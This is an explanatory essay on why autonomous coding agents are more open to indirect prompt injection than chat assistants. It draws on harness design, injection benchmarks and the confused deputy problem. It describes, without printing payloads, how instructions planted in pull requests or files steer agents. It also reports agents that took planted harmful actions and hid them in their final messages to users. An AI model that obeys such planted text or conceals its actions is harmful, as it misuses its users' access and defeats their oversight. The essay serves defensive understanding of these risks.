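# Why autonomous coding agents are more manipulable than interactive assistants

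## What is a coding agent, and how can text manipulate it?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do work on a software project. When asked to fix a bug, it searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns a finished change, with little or no human approval along the way. An interactive assistant runs on the same kind of model but answers in text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best-known coding agents. All of them have to read text that their users did not write, and sometimes whoever wrote it is trying to steer the agent.

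### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Software first converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model then adds new tokens one at a time. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in that window.

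A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it relies on a harness, the ordinary software around it that loads files, carries out tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a request to run a command or edit a file. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides every harness into the same seven parts: the loop that keeps the agent going, the code that communicates with the model, the tools, context window management, permission checks, sub-agent handling, and a way for users to add extensions.

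Any of these parts can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has a harness of about 100 lines. Its only tool is a command line, and its only safety measures are limits on cost and the number of steps. Yet its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problem reports from software projects, are similar to those of systems a thousand times larger. Developers add permission checks to an agent that already works without them.

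### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to the project's introductory file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model. The model's output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, in this case a request to read the introductory file. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The file is now in the model's context window, and the model's next output may be a tool call that edits it. The harness makes the edit, adds the outcome to the prompt, and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool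 call, and control returns to the user.

The prompt grows during this process because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. A page that the agent opened at the second step is still there at the fortieth, a little way below the user's request, unless the window has filled up and the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, and all of them may happen before the user sees a final message. That message reports on work already done, and the main output is usually the changed code on the user's machine.

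### Repositories, pull requests and pipelines

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores its files and a record of every change. Many repositories are on public sites such as GitHub, where strangers can read them and contribute. The simplest contribution is an issue, which is a written suggestion, task or question about the project. To make a pull request, a contributor changes something in a personal copy of the repository and asks the owners to add the change to the original. According to UVic Libraries, the project's collaborators then accept or reject the request. Until they accept it, everything in the pull request, including its title and code, is the contributor's text.

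An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Whoever holds it can do whatever it permits. Automated pipelines, often called CI/CD, run tests, reviews or releases when something happens in a repository, such as the arrival of a pull request. At the start of each pipeline job, GitHub creates a new token that lets the job work only in that repository.

Pipelines traditionally ran fixed scripts, which did the same thing whatever the contributor had written in the description. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes newer pipelines in which an agent reviews pull requests, sorts issues and repairs failing tests. In September 2026, a search of GitHub's public code returned roughly 30,300 pipeline files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Some of these files may not be in daily use, but pipelines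 with agents are clearly no longer rare.

### How much an agent may do alone

Coding tools range in autonomy from chat windows to unattended pipelines, and the levels differ in who makes the final decision on whether an action takes effect. *Soei* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's freedom to evidence about its work, defines five levels. They run from an agent that proposes code while a person applies every change to one that merges and releases software by itself while people set the policy and review the records afterwards. Four levels are enough to describe the products now in use.

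| Level | Who decides before an action takes effect | Claude Code setting | Codex setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The person, who carries out any action | none needed | none needed |
| Approval of each action | The user, at a prompt | Manual | `untrusted` |
| Approval by a classifier | A second model | auto | `on-request` with `auto_review` |
| Unattended run | Nobody at the time; rules apply that someone wrote earlier | `dontAsk` or `bypassPermissions` | `never` |

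The table simplifies how the products behave. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Manual mode stops for most, but not all, actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex's `untrusted` setting lets through a list of trusted commands. Claude Code's two settings for unattended runs also differ considerably. `dontAsk` refuses anything that would need approval unless someone has allowed it in advance, while `bypassPermissions` lets nearly everything run.

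Approval by a classifier is the least familiar of the four. Anthropic introduced it because people tire of clicking "approve" and accept 93% of the prompts anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to the agent's context when a file or web page looks like an attempt to take control. The second is a separate model that examines what the agent is about to do and can block it. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but none of the files or pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot reach it directly. Reading files and editing inside the project folder mostly skip the second check. In current versions, interactive sessions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

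OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a slightly different arrangement, with an enforced limit on which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. Codex works without asking inside that limit, but needs approval from the user or a reviewer agent before going beyond it. A user can remove the approvals and keep the limit, or remove both.

One product can therefore operate at several of these levels, sometimes within an hour, since a keystroke switches modes in Claude Code. It makes little sense to ask how autonomous Claude Code or Codex is in general. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, sensibly classifies each event by the authority the software exercised at the time, not the maximum the product advertises. By that standard, "coding agent" and "interactive assistant" describe two ways of running what may be the same model.

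### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone adds text to a model's input to make the model depart from the instructions of the people entitled to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message into a chatbot to get around the operator's restrictions. Any harm falls on the operator or third parties.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that a model will read while doing someone else's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's honest question gets the answer the candidate chose. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023),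 introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion tools.

The user is the victim of the indirect kind because the task, files, passwords and tokens within the agent's reach all belong to the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or to know who the user is. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threat model, although its attacker plants a malicious script. The attacker changes some files in a repository, either through a pull request or by taking over a contributor's account, then waits for a developer to download the project and make a routine request, such as asking an agent to install it or run its tests. The attacker doesn't know how the developer will phrase that request or what is on the developer's machine.

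### Why instructions and data arrive together

The model can mistake other text for the user's orders because both reach it in the same form. The harness joins the general instructions, any project rules and the user's request into one sequence of tokens, then appends the result of each tool call. Developers mark the segments with role tags, which show whether the text comes from the user or a tool, for example. They also train models to rank these roles, so that text from a tool can inform an answer but should never be treated as an order. But the model only learns this ranking through training, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence under a "tool" label from influencing the output as an order would.

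Other kinds of software can keep instructions separate from data. A database can accept a stranger's input with a guarantee that it will never run as a command. David C doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models, because they only ever predict the next token. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the situation to the old telephone network, which people could operate by whistling because it carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. The fix was to move the signals to a separate channel, but language models still receive instructions and data through the same one.

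There is some direct evidence that role labels are weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to each token. When they put text written by real users under the label for tool output, it still registered as user text at 76–88%, and as tool output at no more than 20%, in the four models they examined. Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted command registered more strongly as user text. When they sorted 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file by this measure, 2% succeeded in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

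All four models were fairly small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones. Training can also greatly lower an attack's success rate without removing the shared stream. That stream explains why manipulation is possible, but one has to measure how often it works for each model and harness.

### A stranger's pull request

Isbarov and colleagues study public projects in which a maintainer has set up an agent to review every pull request. In such a project, a stranger can submit a small fix with an instruction for the agent planted somewhere in the text. The pipeline starts automatically and gives the agent a token for the repository. The token covers everything the job does, whoever prompted it, and may allow the agent to post public comments or change files. The agent has to read the pull request to review it, so the stranger's instruction enters the context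 window along with the maintainer's. If the model treats the stranger's instruction as the maintainer's, its next output is a tool call that follows the stranger's instruction, and the harness executes that call with the project's token.

Now suppose that the maintainer copies the same text into a chat assistant and asks whether the repair looks sound. The planted sentence enters the same kind of token stream and may fool the model just as easily; Greshake and colleagues already noted that pasted text can carry an injection. But the assistant only writes a reply. The reply may wrongly praise the repair or recommend something foolish, but the maintainer would still have to believe it and act on it, as people sometimes do. Some assistants are less passive. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that worked without anyone clicking on the malicious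 email, because the software fetched and displayed the message on its own. With a plain chat window, though, the maintainer still has a chance to notice that something is wrong, whereas in the pipeline the tool call takes effect before anyone has read the review.

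## In what sense are coding agents easier to manipulate?

"Easier to manipulate" can mean that the model in a coding agent follows planted instructions more often than the model in a chat assistant does. It can also mean that the whole system, including the model, its harness and any person who checks the work, carries out planted instructions more often. A model in a chat window may follow many planted instructions without doing harm, while a model that follows only one in 1,000 will still put that one into effect if it can run commands without approval.

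Most published tests measure how often attempts to manipulate the model succeed. They offer little evidence that coding work makes the model itself more susceptible, so the case for calling coding agents more manipulable depends mainly on the rest of the system.

### Following an instruction and carrying it out

Suppose that a system reads text planted by an attacker on *n* occasions. Let *f* be the chance that the model follows the planted instruction on any one of them, *s* the chance that nothing then stops the action, and *L* the average loss when the action goes through. For small probabilities:

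expected loss ≈ *n* × *f* × *s* × *L*

The chance *s* applies only once an attacker has manipulated the model. In a coding agent, a permission check, a sandbox or a reviewer can lower it. In a chat, *s* is the chance that the person believes the reply and acts on it. The formula is approximate because some losses can happen only once. If an attacker needs to steal a password only once, and the occasions are independent, the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ, which is close to *nfs* only while *nfs* is small.

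An agent can cause harm more often than an assistant even if its model is harder to fool, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an assistant's model follows 1% of planted instructions and its user acts on 5% of the resulting bad answers. The chance of harm per exposure is then 0.05%. Suppose an agent's model follows only 0.1% of planted instructions, but 90% of the resulting actions go through. The chance is then 0.09%. Over 10,000 exposures, the assistant would cause five harmful actions and the agent nine. To match the assistant, the agent's model would have to follow no more than about 0.056% of planted instructions.

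The other two terms probably make things worse for the agent. A person might paste one pull request into a chat window, whereas an agent reviewing the same one may open dozens of files, any of which a stranger could have edited. The loss is also likely to be larger when the software holds an access token. But *s* need not be 90%. A tightly confined agent could have a lower *s* than a careless person who pastes whatever the chatbot suggests into a command line. The claim about the system therefore depends on how people usually set up coding agents, and could be false for a different setup.

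### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, paid members of the public to attack agents in a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the competition, as did several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

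Each scenario began partway through an innocent task, and the participant could insert text in one place in a file, web page or tool result. The participant could read the whole conversation so far and knew which action to make the agent take. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 had coding agents working in copies of real open-source projects or reviewing pull requests. Another 18 had tool-use agents, which call ready-made functions for jobs such as shopping or managing email. The other eight had computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard.

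An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message kept that action hidden from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven checked only the action, and two checked only the message.

Attackers succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding agents, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 4.82% on tool-use agents. This is weak evidence against the claim that coding makes the models themselves easier to fool, because the competition included no chat assistant for comparison and the scenarios differed in more than the type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from transcripts of real coding sessions, looked more like the material in the models' safety training.

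Dziemian and colleagues also note that participants chose which scenarios and models to attack, and that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in actual use. They also left out attacks that unfold over several turns and asked vendors to switch off any extra filters.

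The rule about concealment matters for agents that run unattended. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts but met the conditions on its final message in only about 53% of those cases, so its overall score was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, met the conditions in about 24% of such cases and scored 0.5% overall, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. When an agent works in an automated pipeline and nobody reads its final message before the action takes effect, the relevant figures are the 16% and 2% rates of harmful action, not the overall scores.

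Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, but only about twice as often against tool-use agents as against coding agents. General ability doesn't explain the difference between models. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance. The developer's training methods seem to matter more.

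### Results for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. Gray Swan has since turned the attacks that worked best across different models into a benchmark, which it updates after further competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

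| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding, 0.0% in tool use and 4.1% in computer use. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The coding figure combines results from Fable 5.1 and an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products include classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, and when one is triggered, Opus 4.8 may answer instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs. It made no visible difference here: attackers succeeded once in 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four times in 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. It made a very large difference on a harder test, described below.

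Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from October, in which GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. These attacks were different from the ones used on Fable 5.1, so the figures don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is weaker. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon has received perfect scores on other tests even though it can still be fooled.

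### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. On the first attempt, 0.6% of attacks against Fable 5 succeeded, so the formula gives 8.6% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 6.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a first-attempt rate of 0.55% would give 7.9%.

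The same pattern is clearer in older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in 12% of scenarios and no chance in the other 88%, the average success rate for a first attempt would be 0.6%, the same as Fable 5's. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in only 6.4% of scenarios, because most of the later attempts would be in scenarios where none can succeed. These proportions are invented, but any variation between scenarios has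 a similar effect. The concentration of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in computer use suggests that the real scenarios vary a great deal.

An agent with a low average rate can therefore still be quite easy to manipulate on a few tasks. Someone who runs an agent on one kind of task all day, such as reviewing pull requests, needs to know the rate for that task.

An attacker can also try many targets once each instead of trying one target repeatedly. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of victims is 1,000 × *f* × *s*, whether or not some inboxes are easier to attack than others. For the invented agent above, that is 0.9 victims per thousand. An attacker who plants the same text in many public projects doesn't need to compromise any particular one, and a single attempt on each project is harder for its owner to notice than repeated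 attempts.

### The same model on a different test

Anthropic reports different attack success rates for Opus 5 in two system cards. The model's own card, from July 2026, gives 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, while the September card gives 0.4% and 4.8%. The rates rose because the test changed, not because the model became easier to manipulate. The July test had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September runs also had the blocking classifiers switched on, so an older model sometimes answered in place of Opus 5.

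The new attacks are probably the main cause. Anthropic doesn't separate the two changes for Opus 5, but it does compare the answering models for Fable 5, where attacks succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered (1.13% against 1.43%). Fable 5's own score changed similarly. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 2.6% after 15 attempts in July, and Fable 5 scored 6.5% in September.

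A static test measures resistance to a fixed set of known attacks, so a model can do well on it and still fail against a new one. Both cards warn that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security", and both add tests with an adaptive attacker, which improves its attacks by trying them on models.

The adaptive attacker in these tests is Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. This favours the attacker, who normally couldn't practise on the exact task. In September, Gray Swan also tested a stronger version, trained for longer, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had followed 0.4% of first attempts on the static benchmark. Results depend so much on the attacker that no single number can measure how easily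 a model is fooled.

The explanation for the 56.87% is that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a response that Opus 4.8 had written in its place. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and the attacker failed on all of them. Classifiers decide which requests go to Opus 4.8, so those 2,826 may have been easier to resist. Even so, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection would mostly have had Opus 4.8 working on the tasks under attack, so the harness influenced the outcome before any tool call took place.

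The order of the settings also changes from test to test. The table compares coding with computer use. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from a card that VentureBeat reported on in February 2026, and all the others come from sources already discussed. All the Claude figures come from tests without safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection.

| Test | Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
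| Gray Swan competition | 13 models | 2.51% | 3.13% |
| February 2026 card | Opus 4.6 | 0% over 200 attempts | 17.8% on the first attempt |
| Shade, July 2026 | Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Static benchmark, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.3% after 15 attempts | 4.1% after 15 attempts |
| Shade, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 0.07% |

The rows differ in too many ways to compare with one another, but the settings can be compared within each row. Computer use was clearly easier to attack than coding in two rows and slightly easier in the competition. The July test shows no real difference, and in the last row coding was easier to attack. That reversal also comes from the fallback, since Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests in that test and only 10% of the computer-use requests. Apart from that case, these results don't suggest that a model is easier to fool when it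 writes code, but they don't justify concluding that coding protects it either.

### What the harness can prevent

Anthropic also runs one test that compares the same models under the same attacks, with and without extra safeguards. It uses browser agents, which read and act on web pages, and makes ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 2.09% on Opus 5 and 6.04% on Fable 5. With auto mode on, the rates were 0%, 0% and 0.09%.

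In the formula, auto mode's scan of incoming text lowers *f*, and its check on proposed actions lowers *s*. The test doesn't show how much each contributes. The coding tests give some idea of the scan's effect alone. There, the scan reduced the success rate of the stronger version of Shade from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% on Fable 5.1.

The zeros should be read with some caution, because the attacks in the browser test came from trials against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to get past auto mode. An attacker who knew about both checks might do better. Still, the test supports the view that the likelihood of harm depends heavily on the software around the model. It also shows that an agent doesn't necessarily have a high *s* just because no person is watching, though it doesn't show how a classifier compares with an attentive person.

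### One model, with and without an agent around it

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly compares an agent with a plain chatbot. The researchers sent ten harmful requests, three times each, to GPT-4o on its own and then to GPT-4o inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that let the model operate mock-up versions of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn.

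On its own, GPT-4o refused all 30 times. As a web agent, it failed to refuse in 14 of the 30 runs (46.6%, the paper's headline figure) and completed the harmful task in ten (33.3%).

To find the cause, Chiang and colleagues added the parts of the agent one at a time.

The first was where the user's request appears. A system prompt normally contains the developer's general instructions, but OpenHands also copies the user's goal into it. Chiang and colleagues suspected that refusal training had not prepared the model for harmful requests there. With this change alone, the model failed to refuse in two of 30 runs. OpenHands also rewords the request before passing it on, which can make it sound milder. When the researchers removed the rewording from the full agent, outright refusals rose from 16 to 20, but completed tasks stayed at ten.

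The next comparison was between two ways of producing actions. With the goal in the system prompt, the model failed to refuse five times when it had to plan all its actions at once, and eight times when it chose them one by one. A possible reason is that a single step, such as opening a message form, looks harmless even when the whole plan doesn't. With the goal only in the user's message, the model refused every time, whichever way it produced actions.

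The last part was the running record of earlier actions and web pages, which the harness feeds back to the model. It raised the number of runs without a refusal from 8 to 14, and the number in which the model produced a workable harmful plan from 8 to 10. Chiang and colleagues offer several explanations, including the length of the text and the chance to revise a decision after each new page. In some runs the agent refused at first and then went ahead.

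These are small numbers. The effect of the system prompt is two runs in 30, which could easily be chance, and three runs of the same request aren't really independent. The overall difference between none and 14 is more convincing than the account of what each part contributes.

When Chiang and colleagues moved the agent from mock-up sites to real ones, it refused outright in only three of 30 runs, yet it completed just one harmful task because the real pages were too complicated for it. The system had become less dangerous even though the model was more willing to comply. Newer agents are much better at operating software, so this accidental protection has probably shrunk.

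The study applies only partly to coding agents. Its harmful requests came from the user, so the model had to recognise that a request was wrong in itself. A planted instruction may ask for ordinary-looking work, such as approving a pull request, and the model then has to notice that the instruction didn't come from the user. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests can still be bad at this. The study also tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and developers have since trained their models specifically to resist planted instructions. Putting the user's goal in the system prompt was a choice made in one harness, but every coding agent described so far acts step by step and keeps a growing record, so the findings about those two features are the most likely to transfer.

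A cleaner comparison would give one model the same task and planted text each time, and vary only whether it has to ask before acting. It would count separately how often the model follows the text and how often the action takes effect. None of the tests above does this. The competition and the static benchmark include no chat assistant, the browser test varies the automatic checks but not the person's role, and Chiang and colleagues studied a different kind of attack.

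## What is the confused deputy problem?

A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks that authority. The idea helps explain why a planted sentence can do much more damage through an agent than through a chat window. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the software architect Norm Hardy, gave the problem its name and describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

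### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

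Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. The records disappeared in four steps:

1. A customer ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. Because of the licence, it could.
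4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

No check failed, because the operating system only checked the compiler's permission to write to BILL. It never checked the customer's.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in SYSX, because some people may have legitimate access to it, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A rule against BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code for debugging output was correct when written and became unsafe only when the staff granted the licence.

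Tymshare eventually changed the system so that a program could state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect more than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both name a file and grant the right to use it.

### Ambient authority

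*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program names a file, and the operating system applies whatever permissions the program has. The paper compares this to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. If the door needed a key instead, people would have to choose which one to use. Similarly, a compiler with separate keys for its own files and the customer's could use the right one for each job.

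Many operating systems control access with lists that record who may use each file and how. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. The proof is short. When a program makes a request, the system's decision depends on three things:

decision = *A*(program, file, operation)

Suppose Tymshare had replaced the broad licence with a list entry that let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. That would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file. The request would then be (compiler, STAT, write), the same request the compiler makes when it records statistics. The two cases differ only in where the file name came from. *A* doesn't take that into account, so no access list can allow one and refuse the other. Requiring the customer to have permission as well would stop the compiler from recording its statistics,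 because ordinary customers have no right to change STAT.

Miller and colleagues say the compiler was authorized to have the access it used, but used it for the wrong purpose. They also warn that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee safety, because a program that holds separate permissions can still become a confused deputy if it tries each one until its request succeeds.

### The same error in a pull request

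The case of the stranger's pull request, where a maintainer has set up an agent to review every contribution, has much the same structure.

| | Hardy's compiler | Agent reviewing a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model and its harness |
| Requester | A customer | The stranger who wrote the pull request |
| What the requester supplies | A file name | An instruction in ordinary language |
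| Authority misused | The licence to write in SYSX | The pipeline's access token |
| Who checks the request | The operating system | The harness, then GitHub |
| What they check | Whether the compiler may write to the file | Whether the agent may use the tool, and whether the token permits the action |

Information about a request's origin is lost when the model produces a tool call. Until then, the harness can identify which text came from the pull request, because it fetched and labelled that text. The tool call contains a tool's name and inputs, but no record of which text prompted it. The harness carries out the call with the project's token. GitHub checks the token, and it receives the same request whether the maintainer or the stranger prompted it.

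*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It separates the question of who passed authority to whom from the question of where information came from and where it can go. GitHub raises both questions, because the agent needs permission to use it and also reads strangers' text there. An access token helps only with the first question, but Surapani and colleagues argue that a sound decision about a tool call has to consider both.

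An assistant without tools has very little authority to misuse. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, manipulation that would have produced incorrect text causes incorrect actions when the model has tools. If a maintainer accepts a chatbot's bad advice and merges a harmful change, one could call the maintainer the confused deputy, although the maintainer, unlike Hardy's compiler, knows that the code came from a stranger.

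A coding agent on a developer's own computer often has more authority than one in a pipeline. Operating systems normally run a program with the permissions of the person who started it, so unless a sandbox or other rule restricts the agent, it can read and change whatever the developer can, including files unrelated to the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of permissions in systems with several agents, describes the resulting problem as an agent that has permission to act but is used in a way that was not intended.

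### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers should think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Developers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix.

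David C suggests estimating the impact by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the token in the pull-request example only permits comments, the worst outcome is a harmful or misleading comment. If it permits changes to files, the maintainer should assume that the stranger can change them. This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on how often the model follows planted instructions, and measured rates of that vary widely between tests.

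David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's pull request could then do only what the stranger could. If the remaining risk is too great, David C says, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

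The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee, but it's less convincing as a prediction of how often things will go wrong, because a model without a built-in boundary may still follow planted instructions only very rarely. The worst-case estimate is also the same for a model that follows one planted instruction in 10,000 as for one that follows them all. Treating the two alike seems right for an agent that can delete a company's data, but it would rule out a lot of useful work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

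### Where the analogy breaks down

Customers couldn't change the code of Hardy's compiler. The compiler correctly treated the customer's text as a file name, but wrongly used its own authority to access that file. A model can make a more basic mistake by treating a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. Ye and colleagues measured this role confusion.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines confused deputy attacks and indirect prompt injection as different violations. In its version of a confused deputy attack, a known user asks for something they have no right to see. For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own broader permissions. In indirect prompt injection, the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's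 task.

The two problems need different remedies. Checking the employee's own permissions would stop the salary request. The same check wouldn't protect a developer whose agent follows an instruction planted in a downloaded project, because the developer has permission to do everything the agent attempts.

The pull-request example could fall under either heading, depending on whom one counts as the requester. A permission check passes if the requester is the maintainer who set up the pipeline, but fails, as it should, if the requester is the stranger. The broader use of "confused deputy", which David C and Surapani and colleagues adopt, treats the stranger as the requester. This is probably better for designing a pipeline, since the stranger's permissions should set the limit.

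An agent can also make the error Hardy described without mistaking anyone's identity. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant whose user has asked it to order the ingredients for a recipe. Text on the recipe's website specifies which of the user's payment methods to use, and the agent complies. The user wanted the order but never let the website choose how to pay. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, but their formula permits an instruction from an outside source whenever the action serves the user's task, and they say this one does. Even a model that always correctly identified who wrote each piece of text would need another rule for cases like this.

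Models can also confuse two permissions when nobody is attacking them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested office assistants on 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised the first but not the second, which involved writing to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Hardy's compiler also had no way to keep two authorities apart, but unlike the compiler, the models improved when the user told them where the limit was.

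### The lethal trifecta

A confused agent can cause many kinds of harm, and theft of data is the one that has received the most attention. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make it possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content;
- it can communicate with the outside world.

An agent that lacks any one of these can't pass private data to an attacker in this way. The agent that reviews pull requests reads untrusted content and may be able to post public comments, so the risk of theft depends on whether it can also read anything secret. Willison describes a GitHub tool for agents that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also access private repositories and create pull requests, which could expose the private data to an attacker.

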